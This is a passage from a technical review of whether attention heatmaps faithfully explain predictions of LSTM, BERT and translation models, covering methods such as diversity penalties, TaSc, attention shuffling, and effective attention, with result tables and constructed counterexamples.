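In classification, the Diversity LSTM loses at most 2.5 points, but the Orthogonal LSTM loses 5.3 on Diabetes. The drop can be larger on other tasks. On the CNN question-answering dataset, accuracy fell from 63.07% to 58.19% with the Diversity LSTM and to 54.30% with the Orthogonal LSTM.

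Shuffling the attention changed the output considerably in the modified models, but in the ordinary LSTM it had little effect on several datasets. Erasing hidden states in order of attention also flipped decisions much sooner in the modified models. Mohankumar and colleagues plot both results. The shuffling plots show changes in probability, so part of the difference could come from less confident outputs. The erasure results don't have this problem because they are based on changed decisions.

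Attention can have no effect on the output even when conicity is low. Suppose 100 hidden states have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Their conicity is 0.1, but if θ is 5 times their sum, every token score is exactly 5 and no attention distribution can change the output. An encoder could satisfy the penalty this way, by encoding the same prediction in a different direction at each position. The plots show that this mostly did not happen. Mohankumar and colleagues did not measure token scores, which would have shown directly how far apart the penalty pushed them.

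The higher correlations with gradients are partly automatic, for the same reason as with the averaging encoder. However, on the inference dataset SNLI, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.51. The correlations for the ordinary LSTM are higher than those Jain and Wallace reported, partly because Mohankumar and colleagues used Pearson's r to reduce the influence of unimportant words.

### Attention to informative words

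For a test that does not use gradients, Mohankumar and colleagues trained a second network to select a short part of each text, called a rationale, from which the classifier could still predict the label. They then added up the attention on the rationale's words. On SST, the rationale received 35% of the attention in the ordinary LSTM and 62% in the Diversity LSTM, although the Diversity LSTM's rationale was shorter, at 18% of the words compared with 24%.

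The rationale's share of attention rose on all eight classification datasets, but on some of them the rationale also became longer. On Amazon, it grew from 16% of the words to 24%, while its share of attention rose only from 35% to 40%. The ratio of attention share to word share improved clearly on six datasets, barely changed on Anemia, and fell on Amazon.

The ordinary LSTM also gave disproportionate attention to punctuation. On Yelp, punctuation marks are 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention, which the diversity penalty reduced to 3.1%. On Amazon, the penalty reduced their share from 34.0% to 13.8%. Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that the ordinary hidden states summarise the context instead of representing their own words. The earlier example of an LSTM that stores its prediction at a full stop may therefore be plausible.

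Fifteen computer science graduates mostly preferred the Diversity LSTM's heatmaps when they compared pairs of heatmaps for 200 texts from each of four datasets, with three people judging each pair. The majority chose the Diversity LSTM's heatmap as the better explanation for 72.3% of the Yelp reviews. They chose it for 89.5% of the reviews as better at highlighting only important words, but for 64.9% as better at highlighting all the necessary words. The other three datasets have two input texts, and the overall preference there ranged from 62.2% on SNLI to 99.0% on a simple question-answering task. These judgements measure how plausible a heatmap looks to people, and one with less attention on full stops would look better even if the model's decisions depended on them.

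### Scores that ignore context

Chrysostomou and Aletras did not try to change the hidden states. In their method, called Task-Scaling or TaSc, each word has a factor r that depends only on the word itself and multiplies its contribution to the output:

z = Σ α_t r_t s_t

The hidden state at "was" may still contain the sentiment of "waste", but if training gives "was" a factor near 0, that position contributes little no matter how much attention it receives.

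The simplest version, Lin-TaSc, learns one number u for each word in the vocabulary, multiplies the word's embedding by it, and adds up the entries of the result to get r. Feat-TaSc learns a separate number for each dimension of the embedding. Conv-TaSc passes the scaled embedding through a small convolutional filter before adding up its entries. None of the versions uses neighbouring words to calculate r.

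Chrysostomou and Aletras tested five encoders, including the pretrained transformer BERT, each with an attention layer on top. They ranked the words in a text either by attention or by attention multiplied by its gradient, then deleted them in that order until the decision flipped. The table compares ordinary models to those using Lin-TaSc, in percentages averaged over five datasets and two forms of attention.

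| Encoder | Flips after deleting the top word, by attention | The same, by product | Words deleted before a flip, by attention | The same, by product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 6.2 → 4.8 | 8.3 → 12.8 | 56 → 48 | 44 → 20 |
| GRU | 6.2 → 5.7 | 8.3 → 14.2 | 57 → 45 | 43 → 16 |
| BERT | 4.8 → 6.2 | 5.7 → 8.0 | 59 → 46 | 52 → 29 |
| Convolutional | 9.3 → 6.2 | 13.9 → 14.7 | 45 → 47 | 27 → 16 |
| No context | 8.0 → 6.0 | 13.7 → 14.6 | 41 → 43 | 17 → 15 |

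TaSc improves the product ranking for every encoder, and most for the recurrent ones. Without TaSc, the LSTM needed more than twice as many deletions as the encoder that processes each word separately, but with TaSc the two are close. We would expect this if context mixing caused the difference. On the Anemia records, the average number of words to delete fell from 220 to 44.

TaSc does not improve the ordinary heatmap in the same way. For every encoder except BERT, deleting the word with the most attention flipped fewer decisions with TaSc than without it. This may be because TaSc makes a word's effective weight α_t r_t, so a heatmap of α_t alone leaves out a factor that can be close to 0 or even negative. The gradient with respect to α_t includes this factor, so the product ranking takes it into account. TaSc therefore makes a better explanation available through the product ranking, but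 not through the attention weights that people usually print.

The loss in accuracy was small. Lin-TaSc lowered F1 by at most 2 points and sometimes raised it, though Feat-TaSc lowered it by 6 points with BERT on SST in one configuration.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that the product ranking with TaSc needed fewer deletions than leave-one-out importance, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients in 40 of 50 comparisons. However, they calculated the other rankings on models without TaSc. Adding TaSc usually reduced the deletions needed under those rankings too, so part of the advantage comes from TaSc making the classifier's decisions easier to flip.

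### What a sensitive heatmap can still omit

These studies make a good case that context mixing causes much of the insensitivity found in 2019. Penalising the distance to the embeddings, penalising conicity and rescaling words are quite different interventions, but all make recurrent classifiers depend more on a few positions. Jukić and colleagues, who include Tutek and Šnajder, later applied tying and the conicity penalty to an LSTM classifier and to DistilBERT, and found that saliency methods then agreed better with one another on every dataset, with little loss of accuracy. Methods can agree and still be wrong, but the result suggests that mixed hidden states also cause difficulties for explanations other than attention heatmaps.

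Greater sensitivity shows that the attention weights now affect the output, but the highlighted words may still not fully explain the prediction. In a constructed example, "the film is not good", the encoder has carried "not" into the hidden state at "good". That position has a token score of −6 and 0.9 of the attention, while the other four words have scores of 0 and share the rest. The probability of "positive" is 0.005. Swapping the weights of "good" and "film" raises it to 0.46, so the prediction is very sensitive to attention. But the heatmap highlights "good" as the reason for a negative prediction and barely shows "not", even though removing "not" could make the prediction positive.

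None of the three methods rules this out, and the accuracy figures suggest that the modified encoders still use context. On Amazon, the Diversity LSTM is 5 points more accurate than the network that processes each word separately. That improvement must come from information about other words, and a heatmap assigns this information to whichever position holds it. On SST, the Diversity LSTM is no more accurate than the network without context, so its heatmap may omit less, but a simpler classifier would have been just as accurate.

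The new heatmaps also can't be used to check an ordinary LSTM that is already deployed, because they describe newly trained classifiers and the LSTM may base its decisions on different evidence. Tutek and Šnajder recommend tying or the masked-word objective to anyone who wants to interpret attention, but warn that neither is sufficient, because a single bad explanation could have consequences where people act on it. They add that most of these datasets lack human annotations of the relevant words, so it is hard to tell how often a heatmap still highlights the wrong ones.

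## Inference, question answering and translation compared with classification

Most of the experiments so far used classifiers with a single input text. Vashishth and colleagues argue that such classifiers hardly need attention, which makes them a poor place to test it. When they replaced the attention weights in recurrent models for inference, question answering and translation, performance fell much further than it did in single-text classifiers. They conclude that in tasks with two texts, the weights reflect the reasoning behind a prediction.

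### Replacing the weights on different tasks

Vashishth and colleagues compared learned attention weights with equal, random and shuffled ones. They applied the equal and random weights either only at test time or in both training and testing, and the shuffled weights only at test time. In inference, as in the models described earlier, the query comes from the hypothesis (the second sentence), and the attention weights apply to the words of the premise (the first). In translation, the query comes from the decoder, the part of the network that produces the translation.

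The table gives their results for additive attention. Scores are accuracies in percent, except for the two translation datasets at the bottom, which use BLEU. BLEU measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The last three columns give the points lost. The bAbI datasets contain artificial stories and questions that require one, two or three facts from them.

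| Dataset | Score with learned attention | Loss when trained with equal weights | Loss from equal weights at test time only | Loss from shuffling at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| IMDB | 90.7 | 0.8 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | 41.8 | 42.9 | 41.0 |
| MNLI | 61.1 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 27.6 |
| CNN questions | 63.4 | 30.8 | 55.9 | 54.8 |
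| bAbI, one fact | 96.1 | 44.4 | 63.4 | 67.8 |
| bAbI, two facts | 95.8 | 47.4 | 60.4 | 68.3 |
| bAbI, three facts | 92.8 | 48.4 | 62.1 | 66.7 |
| Multi30k | 31.3 | 10.4 | 29.4 | 29.7 |
| News Commentary | 12.6 | 8.7 | 11.8 | 12.1 |

Shuffling the attention weights lowers the score by 0.9 points on AG News, but by 41.0 on SNLI and 54.8 on the CNN questions. On Multi30k, it reduces BLEU from 31.3 to 1.6. Results were similar with a second attention design for each kind of task.

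Random weights hurt performance about as much as equal weights, probably because the two are similar. Vashishth and colleagues drew a random number between 0 and 1 for each position and divided each by their sum. In a long text, this moves only about a quarter of the attention away from uniform. Shuffling the learned weights is a harsher test when they are concentrated on a few words.

### Changed decisions in classification

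Vashishth and colleagues' claim that altering attention has little effect on text classification is fair for SST and AG News, but not for IMDB and Yelp. On those two datasets, replacing the weights at test time lowered accuracy by 5.1 to 10.7 points across their two classifier designs. Shuffling the weights changed enough of the additive IMDB classifier's predictions to raise its error rate from 9.3% to 14.4%.

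The loss in accuracy also understates how many decisions changed. Shuffling can turn a wrong answer into a right one, which offsets part of the loss. On a dataset with more than two ratings, it can also replace one wrong answer with another, which does not affect accuracy.

These losses are compatible with the small output changes that Jain and Wallace plotted. Suppose shuffling changes the output by 0.01 for 950 of 1,000 reviews and by 0.6 for the other 50. The average change is 0.04, but up to 5% of the decisions may have flipped. The median change over many shuffles can hide even more flips, because almost half of the shuffles could reverse a decision without raising the median.

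### Why retraining recovers some of the loss

On IMDB, training with equal attention weights avoids most of the loss, apparently because the token scores then provide the emphasis that learned attention otherwise would.

The same adaptation recovers 19 of the 29.4 BLEU points lost on Multi30k and 25 of the 56 points lost on the CNN questions, but only 1.1 points on SNLI. The SNLI model trained with equal weights has an accuracy of 33.9%, no better than always giving the same one of the three answers. The MNLI model is barely better, at 34.5%.

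Retraining with equal weights fails on pair tasks because of the architecture. In Vashishth and colleagues' formulas for these tasks, the classifier receives only Σ α_t h_t, where the h_t are the hidden states of the premise, so the hypothesis affects the output only through the weights α_t. If the weights are equal, the classifier receives the same vector for a given premise regardless of the hypothesis, and it cannot learn to judge whether an unseen hypothesis follows from that premise.

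In question answering, equal weights similarly prevent the classifier from using one of the two texts. If the question supplies the query, as in Jain and Wallace's models, the classifier has to predict the answer from the passage alone, perhaps by choosing a name that appears often. That would explain why accuracy on the CNN questions reaches only 32.6% after training with equal weights. In translation, the decoder still receives the words it has already produced and an average of the source sentence's hidden states, so it can keep two thirds of its BLEU score on Multi30k.

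### Inference with another route for the hypothesis

The large losses on SNLI may therefore be due to this design more than to the task. Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, gave the hypothesis a second route to the classifier. Their second LSTM starts from the final state of the first, so its last output vector h_N has processed both sentences. The classifier combines this vector with the attention-weighted premise r:

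h* = tanh(W_p r + W_x h_N)

Without attention, their model reached 80.9% on SNLI. Attention raised this to 82.3%, and a version that computes new weights for every word of the hypothesis reached 83.5%. Attention thus added 1.4 to 2.6 points, compared with 41.8 in the model of Vashishth and colleagues. An earlier LSTM without attention, which encoded the two sentences separately and passed both vectors to the classifier, had scored 77.6%, slightly above the 75.7% that Vashishth and colleagues' model reached with attention.

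Vashishth and colleagues also tested a variant based on this work, in which the second encoder starts from the first one's final state. Training it with equal attention weights still lowered its accuracy from 78.1% to 33.9%, so h_N evidently had no direct route to their classifier. Rocktäschel and colleagues advised caution in interpreting attention weights because their model did not have to rely solely on the attended representation. The same caution applies to any pair-sequence model with a second route to the classifier.

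### Necessary attention and faithful heatmaps

Shuffling's large effect on predictions is easy to explain when the hypothesis can affect the output only through attention. The model encodes the premise without seeing the hypothesis, so the premise's token scores are the same for every hypothesis. The model can give "entailment" for one hypothesis and "contradiction" for another only by reweighting these scores. By the earlier bound, the scores must be far enough apart for new weights to change the answer.

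In a constructed example, a premise has three positions, with token scores of 5 for "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" respectively and 0 for the other labels. The attention layer compares the hypothesis with the premise and puts 0.9 of the weight on the position for the right answer, giving that answer a probability of 0.97. Equal weights give each answer a probability of one third. A random shuffle of the weights leaves the large weight on the right position a third of the time, so accuracy falls from 100% to 33%.

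This model needs attention to make its predictions, but the heatmap does not show which words they depend on. It would highlight the first word of the premise for every entailed hypothesis, even if that word were "a". The highlighted position stores an answer that the attention layer selects, and the heatmap does not show the comparison that justified the selection. The heatmaps of trained models may well be more informative, but the accuracy losses would look the same either way.

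A large loss of accuracy thus shows that a model needs its attention weights, but not that the weights identify the important words. Shuffling the numbers inside each hidden state would presumably also ruin accuracy, yet that would not be evidence that the largest number explains the prediction. The losses do rule out the objection that the output of these models hardly depends on attention.

### The gating argument

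Vashishth and colleagues explain the contrast between tasks by the gating argument mentioned earlier. A gated layer computes

f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X))

The layer transforms the input X with a function f and multiplies the result, entry by entry, by the sigmoid of g(X), whose values lie between 0 and 1. Attention over a single text has this form if f leaves the hidden states unchanged, g(h_t) = cᵀ tanh(Wh_t + b), and a softmax replaces the sigmoid. Attention does not have this form when its weights also depend on a second text or on the decoder's state, so Vashishth and colleagues infer that the weights fail to reflect the model's reasoning only when they depend on a single text.

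Replacing sigmoid with softmax makes some difference, because sigmoid gates open and close independently, while softmax weights must sum to one. But even if we accept the reduction, the inference does not follow, because a gate can strongly affect the output.

Results in single-sequence tasks also contradict the argument. Shuffling greatly changes the predictions for diabetic patients, even though the Diabetes classifier has only one input text. Tying hidden states to their words' embeddings made Tutek and Šnajder's IMDB classifier far more sensitive to shuffling. The attention layer acted as a gate both before and after this change, so gating cannot explain why a classifier is insensitive.

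The attention layer in an inference model is also a gate for any one hypothesis, because the query is constant, as it is in a classifier with a learned query. Jain and Wallace's tests change the weights for one input at a time and keep the hypothesis fixed, so the arithmetic of a single test is the same for both kinds of model.

The number of texts matters indirectly. With a single text, a recurrent encoder can do most of the processing before the attention layer, and many hidden states can support the same answer. A model that encodes two texts separately has to compare them in the attention layer if it can't do so elsewhere. This would also explain why Rocktäschel and colleagues' model, whose second LSTM can compare the sentences, gains little from attention.

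### Erasing one weight

Vashishth and colleagues repeated Serrano and Smith's single-erasure test on single-sequence tasks, pair-sequence tasks and translation. The test compares the effect of erasing the most attended position with that of erasing a random one. In single-sequence tasks, erasing the most attended position usually had little more effect, even when its weight was much larger. In pair-sequence tasks and translation, erasing it changed the output substantially more than erasing the random one.

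This supports using attention to rank hidden states in these tasks, since the state with the most weight usually mattered more than another. Vashishth and colleagues go further and conclude that attention correlates with measures of feature importance when a model needs it. Jain and Wallace's results do not support this. With an LSTM encoder, their mean Kendall's τ between attention and gradients was only 0.23, 0.17 and 0.30 on the three bAbI datasets. These values and the earlier ones for the CNN questions and SNLI show that agreement was no better on tasks with two texts than on tasks with one. The erasure and gradient results are compatible because erasure ranks hidden states, while gradients rank words.

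### A manual evaluation

Vashishth and colleagues also asked annotators to judge whether the three words with the largest attention weights were relevant to the model's prediction. For each of IMDB and bAbI, the annotators saw heatmaps for 100 random examples with the original weights, mixed with 100 with shuffled weights. The annotators agreed closely with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 on IMDB and 0.82 on bAbI, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The table gives percentages of the examples in each group.

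| Top three words and prediction | IMDB, original | IMDB, shuffled | bAbI, original | bAbI, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, correct | 79.5 | 9.5 | 97 | 9.5 |
| Relevant, wrong | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| Not relevant, correct | 11.5 | 74.5 | 1 | 14.5 |
| Not relevant, wrong | 4.5 | 13.5 | 0.5 | 63.5 |

The original heatmaps highlighted relevant words in 84% of the IMDB examples and 98.5% of the bAbI examples. Shuffling reduced these figures to 12% and 22%. Prediction accuracy fell only from 91% to 84% on IMDB, but from 98% to 24% on bAbI.

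On the shuffled bAbI examples, the model was right in 43% of the cases where the large weights happened to fall on relevant words, and in 19% of the others. On IMDB, it was right in 79% and 85%, respectively. Attention to relevant words seems to have helped on bAbI and made no visible difference on IMDB, but the large weights fell on relevant words in only about 22 bAbI examples and 12 IMDB examples.

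The judgements measure only plausibility. bAbI is also unusually easy, because its stories consist of short, simple statements, of which only one to three bear on the question. A film review can contain good evidence in many places. Vashishth and colleagues give the example "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video", in which "great", "too" and "bad" received the most attention. They see this as gating, because the weights favour words relevant to either sentiment. However, attention weights cannot be negative, so they would highlight evidence for both sides in a pair-sequence task too.

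### Alternative attention for inference and question answering

If attention is harder to replace when a model needs it, a trained adversary should have less success on these tasks. Wen and colleagues report that their adversaries reached an attention distance (JSD) between 0.19 and 0.66 on seven classification datasets, but that the same method did not appear to produce different attention on bAbI and SNLI. They mention the bAbI and SNLI result in one sentence without figures, so it is unclear how many settings they tried or how much the attention changed.

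Jain and Wallace searched separately for each input and found alternative attention distributions on both SNLI and bAbI. Their SNLI example pairs the hypothesis "a man is running on foot" with a premise about a man standing outside an ice cream shop and holding up his bike. New weights over the premise changed the output by 0.002. In their bAbI example, the story is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question asks where Sandra is. New weights changed the output by 0.003.

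Both texts support the answer in more than one place. "Standing" and "holding his bike" each conflict with running, and both sentences about the garden end with the right place. The bAbI example is particularly weak evidence against attention, since a model could attend to John's sentence by mistake and still answer correctly. A person would call that heatmap wrong, but if John and Sandra had gone to different places, the same mistake would usually change the answer.

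The two sets of results are compatible because the search solves an easier problem. It only has to find weights that preserve one answer for one pair of texts, whereas the adversary must use a single set of parameters to move attention on every pair and still distinguish the hypotheses. However, in the constructed example with three positions, even a complete adversarial model could make the same predictions with very different heatmaps by storing the answers in a different order. The failure that Wen and colleagues report may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of training such a model as to any property of attention.

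Using their own measure of attention, Wen and colleagues also found that a hidden state's attention rank agreed less with its mutual information with the output in question answering and inference than in classification. This is evidence against Vashishth and colleagues' conclusion.

### Replacing attention for one translated word

Vashishth and colleagues shuffled attention for every output word in translation. A wrong word then became part of the context for the next one, so errors could accumulate. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, avoided this by changing the attention weights for one output word at a time and leaving the rest of the translation as it was. They then checked whether their German-to-English LSTM model still produced the same word.

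In one example, the model attends mainly to "verfügbar" when it writes "accessible". It still writes "accessible" with most of its attention on "alle" ("everyone") and none on "verfügbar". The table shows how often the output word stayed the same over a test set of 139,465 tokens. Function words such as "the" and "of", counted together with punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker, made up 68% of these tokens.

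| Change to the attention weights | Function words kept, % | Content words kept, % |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle, so that the largest weight moves | 33 | 6 |
| Make all weights equal | 53 | 11 |
| Remove the largest weight | 52 | 15 |
| At least one of these three changes | 68 | 21 |
| Set all weights to zero | 9 | 0 |
| Attend only to the top position | 71 | 83 |
| Keep the largest weight, spread the rest evenly | 86 | 86 |

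Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention weights cannot reliably explain the model's decisions. They note that 68% and 21% are lower bounds, because they tried only three kinds of replacement and a full search might find more. However, one of the three gives every word equal weight, so it does not single out a different word. Their criterion is also looser than Jain and Wallace's in one respect, because the probability of the predicted word can fall a long way as long as that word still ranks first.

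The results for content words are more favourable to attention than this conclusion suggests. The most attended hidden state was enough by itself to produce 83% of content words, and removing it left only 15% unchanged. Few classification experiments favoured the top position so clearly. As in classification, though, the result concerns hidden states, not individual words.

Moradi and colleagues point out that function words depend more on the English words already written. This also seems to explain why some content words often survived a replacement. "Course" survived in 87% of its occurrences and "states" in 73%, and both often complete a fixed phrase. The end-of-sentence marker survived in 94%, so Moradi and colleagues advise against using attention to find out why a translation stops too early, a common cause of missing content.

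Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021) later used such replacements to measure faithfulness in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, by testing whether the output changes when the attention weights that matter most for it are disturbed. They also proposed a training objective that raises this measure, and reported that it did not reduce translation quality and sometimes improved it. Like the modified encoders for classification, this method produces a new model whose output depends more on its attention, and does not establish what the heatmaps of existing models mean.

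Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention heatmaps for translation. Even in that task, saliency methods matched source words to their translations more accurately than attention did, according to a 2019 study by Ding and others that Bastings and Filippova cite.

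## Transformer classifiers and large language models

Most of the experiments so far altered a single attention layer on top of an encoder. In a transformer, the encoder itself consists of attention layers, which combine information across words as an LSTM encoder would. A transformer also computes thousands of attention distributions for one text, so an experiment that changes attention has to specify which weights it changes.

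### Many distributions for one text

The base version of BERT, which most studies below use, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Each head computes a square matrix A, in which row i is the attention distribution of position i over all positions in the text. A text of 128 tokens has 128 distributions per head, or 18,432 in total.

Leaving out normalisation, each attention layer updates the vector x_i at position i as follows:

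x_i ← x_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij v^h_j

Here v^h_j is the value vector that head h computes from position j. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The first x_i on the right-hand side is the residual connection, which carries each position's vector past the attention layer. Even if every head gives no weight to "waste", the vector at that position still reaches the next layer.

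In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested how well each input word can be recovered from BERT's hidden states. They trained a function to map the hidden states back to the input embeddings, then checked whether the nearest embedding in the sentence was the right one. It usually was, though less often in later layers. A gradient-based measure also showed strong mixing between words. A word's contribution to the hidden state at its own position shrank with depth, but usually remained the largest single contribution. An attention weight in a late layer therefore still applies to a mixture of words, as in an LSTM.

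BERT places a classification token before the text, and the classifier uses only that token's final hidden state. In the last layer, the other positions' attention affects only their own final states, which the classifier does not use. For an input of 128 tokens, one could therefore replace 127 of the 128 rows in every last-layer head with any other distributions without changing the prediction. A heatmap of one of those rows cannot explain the prediction, however sensible it looks. The same holds for a language model that predicts the next word from the final state of the last token.

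The closest counterpart to Jain and Wallace's experiments would change only the classification token's row of attention weights in the last layer, since this keeps all the hidden states below that layer fixed. Even then, the logit would not be an exact weighted average of token scores, because the attention output passes through normalisation and a feed-forward network. Changing attention in an earlier layer also alters the hidden states from which all later layers compute their own attention.

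### Shuffling self-attention

Vashishth and colleagues shuffled attention weights in transformers as well as in recurrent models. They fine-tuned BERT on single-text and two-text tasks and trained a standard transformer for English–German translation. At test time, they shuffled the attention weights in more and more layers and measured accuracy or BLEU.

Shuffling substantially hurt performance on all three kinds of task. The paper plots the results instead of listing them, so they are hard to compare exactly with those for the recurrent models. In the recurrent single-text classifiers, shuffling lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on average. In the translation model, altering the first step of the decoder or the attention between encoder and decoder did the most damage and almost stopped information from reaching the decoder.

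The single-text result is the most interesting because it contradicts a simple division between one-text and two-text tasks. Vashishth and colleagues explain it with their gating argument. In self-attention, each weight depends on a second position as well as the one that receives it, so the layer no longer reduces to a gate.

A simpler explanation is that shuffling several layers of BERT disrupts the processing of the text, whereas the LSTM in the recurrent classifiers had already processed the intact text before any attention weights changed. In BERT, each position collects information from the wrong words, so the later layers receive hidden states unlike any from training. Scrambling the connections inside an LSTM would presumably also ruin its predictions. As with the recurrent models that take two texts, the drop in performance shows that BERT needs its attention weights, but it does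 not show that those weights identify the important words.

### Different weights with the same head output

For a single head, we can prove that alternative weights exist. Brunner and colleagues start from the fact that a head's output is AV, where A is the matrix of attention weights and V has one value vector per row. If a change à satisfies ÃV = 0, adding it to A doesn't change the head's output or anything the model computes afterwards.

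In BERT, each head's value vectors have 64 numbers. For a text of 128 tokens, each row of A contains 128 weights. A change to one row leaves the head's output unchanged if it satisfies 64 linear equations, one for each output number. The changes to the weights must also sum to 0 so that the new weights still sum to 1. These 65 equations in 128 unknowns have at least 63 linearly independent solutions.

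The weights must also stay nonnegative, but the original weights are all positive, so a small enough step in any of these 63 directions is allowed. Infinitely many attention distributions therefore give exactly the same output. A text of n tokens has at least n − 65 free directions, which is 447 for 512 tokens. For 65 tokens or fewer, there are generally none.

This differs from the 2019 results in two ways. Jain and Wallace allowed the prediction to change slightly, while here nothing after the head changes. Alternative weights also have to preserve all 64 numbers in a head's output, whereas in a binary classifier with one attention layer they only have to preserve the logit. A 19-word sentence can therefore have many alternatives in the 2019 sense, even though only one set of weights generally produces each head's output. Keeping every head's output fixed guarantees the same prediction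 but isn't necessary for it, so a transformer may have alternatives that this count omits.

As with the single attention layer, the number of directions does not determine how far the weights can move. In a constructed head with three tokens and one-dimensional value vectors 1, 0 and 3, the only direction that preserves both the output and the sum of the weights is (−3, 2, 1).

| Original weights | Head output | Alternatives at the two ends of the range |
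|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 2.95 | (0, 0.017, 0.983) and (0.025, 0, 0.975) |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.33 | (0, 0.56, 0.44) and (0.83, 0, 0.17) |

In the first row, the third token has almost all the attention under every alternative, while in the second row, the token with the most attention can change. Brunner and colleagues acknowledge that the original weights can limit the alternatives. If an original weight is close to zero, only a very small step is possible in any direction that lowers it, and if one token has all the attention, there may be no alternative.

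Their proof also doesn't require that the head could produce the new weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection to the 2019 search was similar. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a stricter definition, which counts alternative weights only if the head could compute them itself.

Far fewer alternatives may remain if the head must be able to produce them from its queries and keys. A head scores each position by comparing a query vector with that position's key vector. Suppose the keys are fixed and only the query, which has 64 numbers in BERT, can vary. The distributions over 128 tokens form a set of dimension 127. Those the head can produce form a subset of dimension at most 64, and those that preserve its output generally form a subset of dimension 63. Two such subsets usually meet only at isolated points, so the continuous range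 of alternatives would disappear. Changing the keys as well would allow more freedom, but it might also change the values, because both are computed from the same hidden states.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the head's output. They split the attention matrix A into a component that V maps to zero and a component orthogonal to it, which they call effective attention. Effective attention gives the same output as A, and any two attention matrices that give the same output with the same V have the same effective attention.

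In tests of BERT on Wikipedia texts of up to 128 tokens, raw and effective attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens. For longer texts, the correlation between them fell as length increased. Raw attention in the middle layers peaked at the separator token, a marker that BERT places after each text. Effective attention did not have this peak.

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested this on five language tasks with a fine-tuned BERT. They sorted attention matrices by visual pattern, using an image classifier trained on 400 hand-labelled examples. In a vertical stripe, most positions attend to the same token, usually a separator or the classification token. In a block, positions attend to other words within the same sentence. The table gives estimated percentages and counts matrices with both a stripe and a diagonal as stripes.

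| Dataset | Task | Stripes, raw → effective | Blocks, raw → effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Inference | 43.1 → 14.3 | 4.5 → 32.6 |
| MRPC | Detecting paraphrases | 46.7 → 16.6 | 3.4 → 25.5 |
| QNLI | Question answering as inference | 43.1 → 8.5 | 4.7 → 29.3 |
| STS-B | Sentence similarity | 37.3 → 14.2 | 4.0 → 36.0 |
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 17.6 → 15.4 | 38.5 → 33.8 |

Blocks mostly replace the stripes on the four tasks with two input texts, but little changes on SST-2, the only task with one. In the last layer, the classification token's attention also shifts from separators and punctuation towards nouns, verbs and pronouns on most tasks. Its attention to itself does not fall, although a single example in Brunner and colleagues' paper had suggested that it would. Sun and Marasović recommend using effective attention to study transformers because it is the part of attention that contributes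 to the output.

Some of these figures may be unreliable. The raw percentages for RTE and QNLI are identical in four of the five pattern categories, which looks like a copying error. The MRPC result is also surprisingly large. Brunner and colleagues counted an average of 58 tokens per MRPC text, and raw and effective attention should usually be identical for texts that short. The calculation may have included padding, the filler tokens that bring all the texts in a batch to the same length. Effective attention could then differ from raw attention even where the weights on the real words are unique.

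The argument for effective attention also has a more basic problem. In the constructed head, the original weights were 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, and the first token contributed 0.01 to the output of 2.95. The effective attention is 0.295, 0 and 0.885, which wrongly suggests that the first token contributed 0.295. Effective attention is the set of numbers with the smallest sum of squares that reproduces the output. This makes it unique, but it does not measure how much each position contributed.

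Effective weights can also be negative and need not sum to 1. Naim and Asher (2024) object in *On explaining with attention matrices* that this makes the weights hard to interpret, and they propose a variant called efficient attention. It removes only changes that preserve both the output and the sum of the weights, so each row still sums to 1.

They also claim to prove that efficient weights are never negative, but the constructed head has efficient weights of 0.22, −0.13 and 0.91. The error is in the proof's step from n tokens to n + 1, which applies the result for n tokens to weights that no longer sum to 1. Efficient attention is still unique for a given output and given value vectors, but it is not always a probability distribution.

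Naim and Asher report that the original and adversarial weights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments have nearly the same efficient attention. This follows from the definition of efficient attention if both sets of weights give the same average of the same vectors. The result therefore shows that efficient attention discards the differences between the two heatmaps, not that the original heatmap was a faithful explanation.

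### Replacing attention with constants

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) averaged each head's attention matrices over many texts and used this average for every input. Information still passes between words, but the amount depends only on their positions, not on the text's content.

They applied this to the base and large versions of BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on six tasks. They kept all the models' parameters fixed and trained a small classifier on the hidden states of all the layers. Replacing every attention matrix lowered scores by 8% on average, relative to the same models with ordinary attention. Replacing only the half that seemed to depend least on the input made little difference and sometimes improved scores.

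The next table gives their results for the base version of RoBERTa. The last row gives the results with the attention heads' contribution removed. CoLA tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, and its score is a correlation, where guessing scores 0. The other scores are accuracies or F1 scores.

| Attention | CoLA | MRPC | SST-2 | MNLI | Named entities | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
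| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Constant average | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| None | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

The averages make constant attention look better than it is, because the new classifier can do well on several tasks without attention. On SST-2, attention raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.91, and constant attention keeps 7 of those 11 points. On MNLI, where the model has to compare two sentences, it keeps only 3 of the 12 points that attention adds. Hassid and colleagues report a largest relative drop of 20%, but the drop on CoLA, from 0.47 to 0.31, is 34%.

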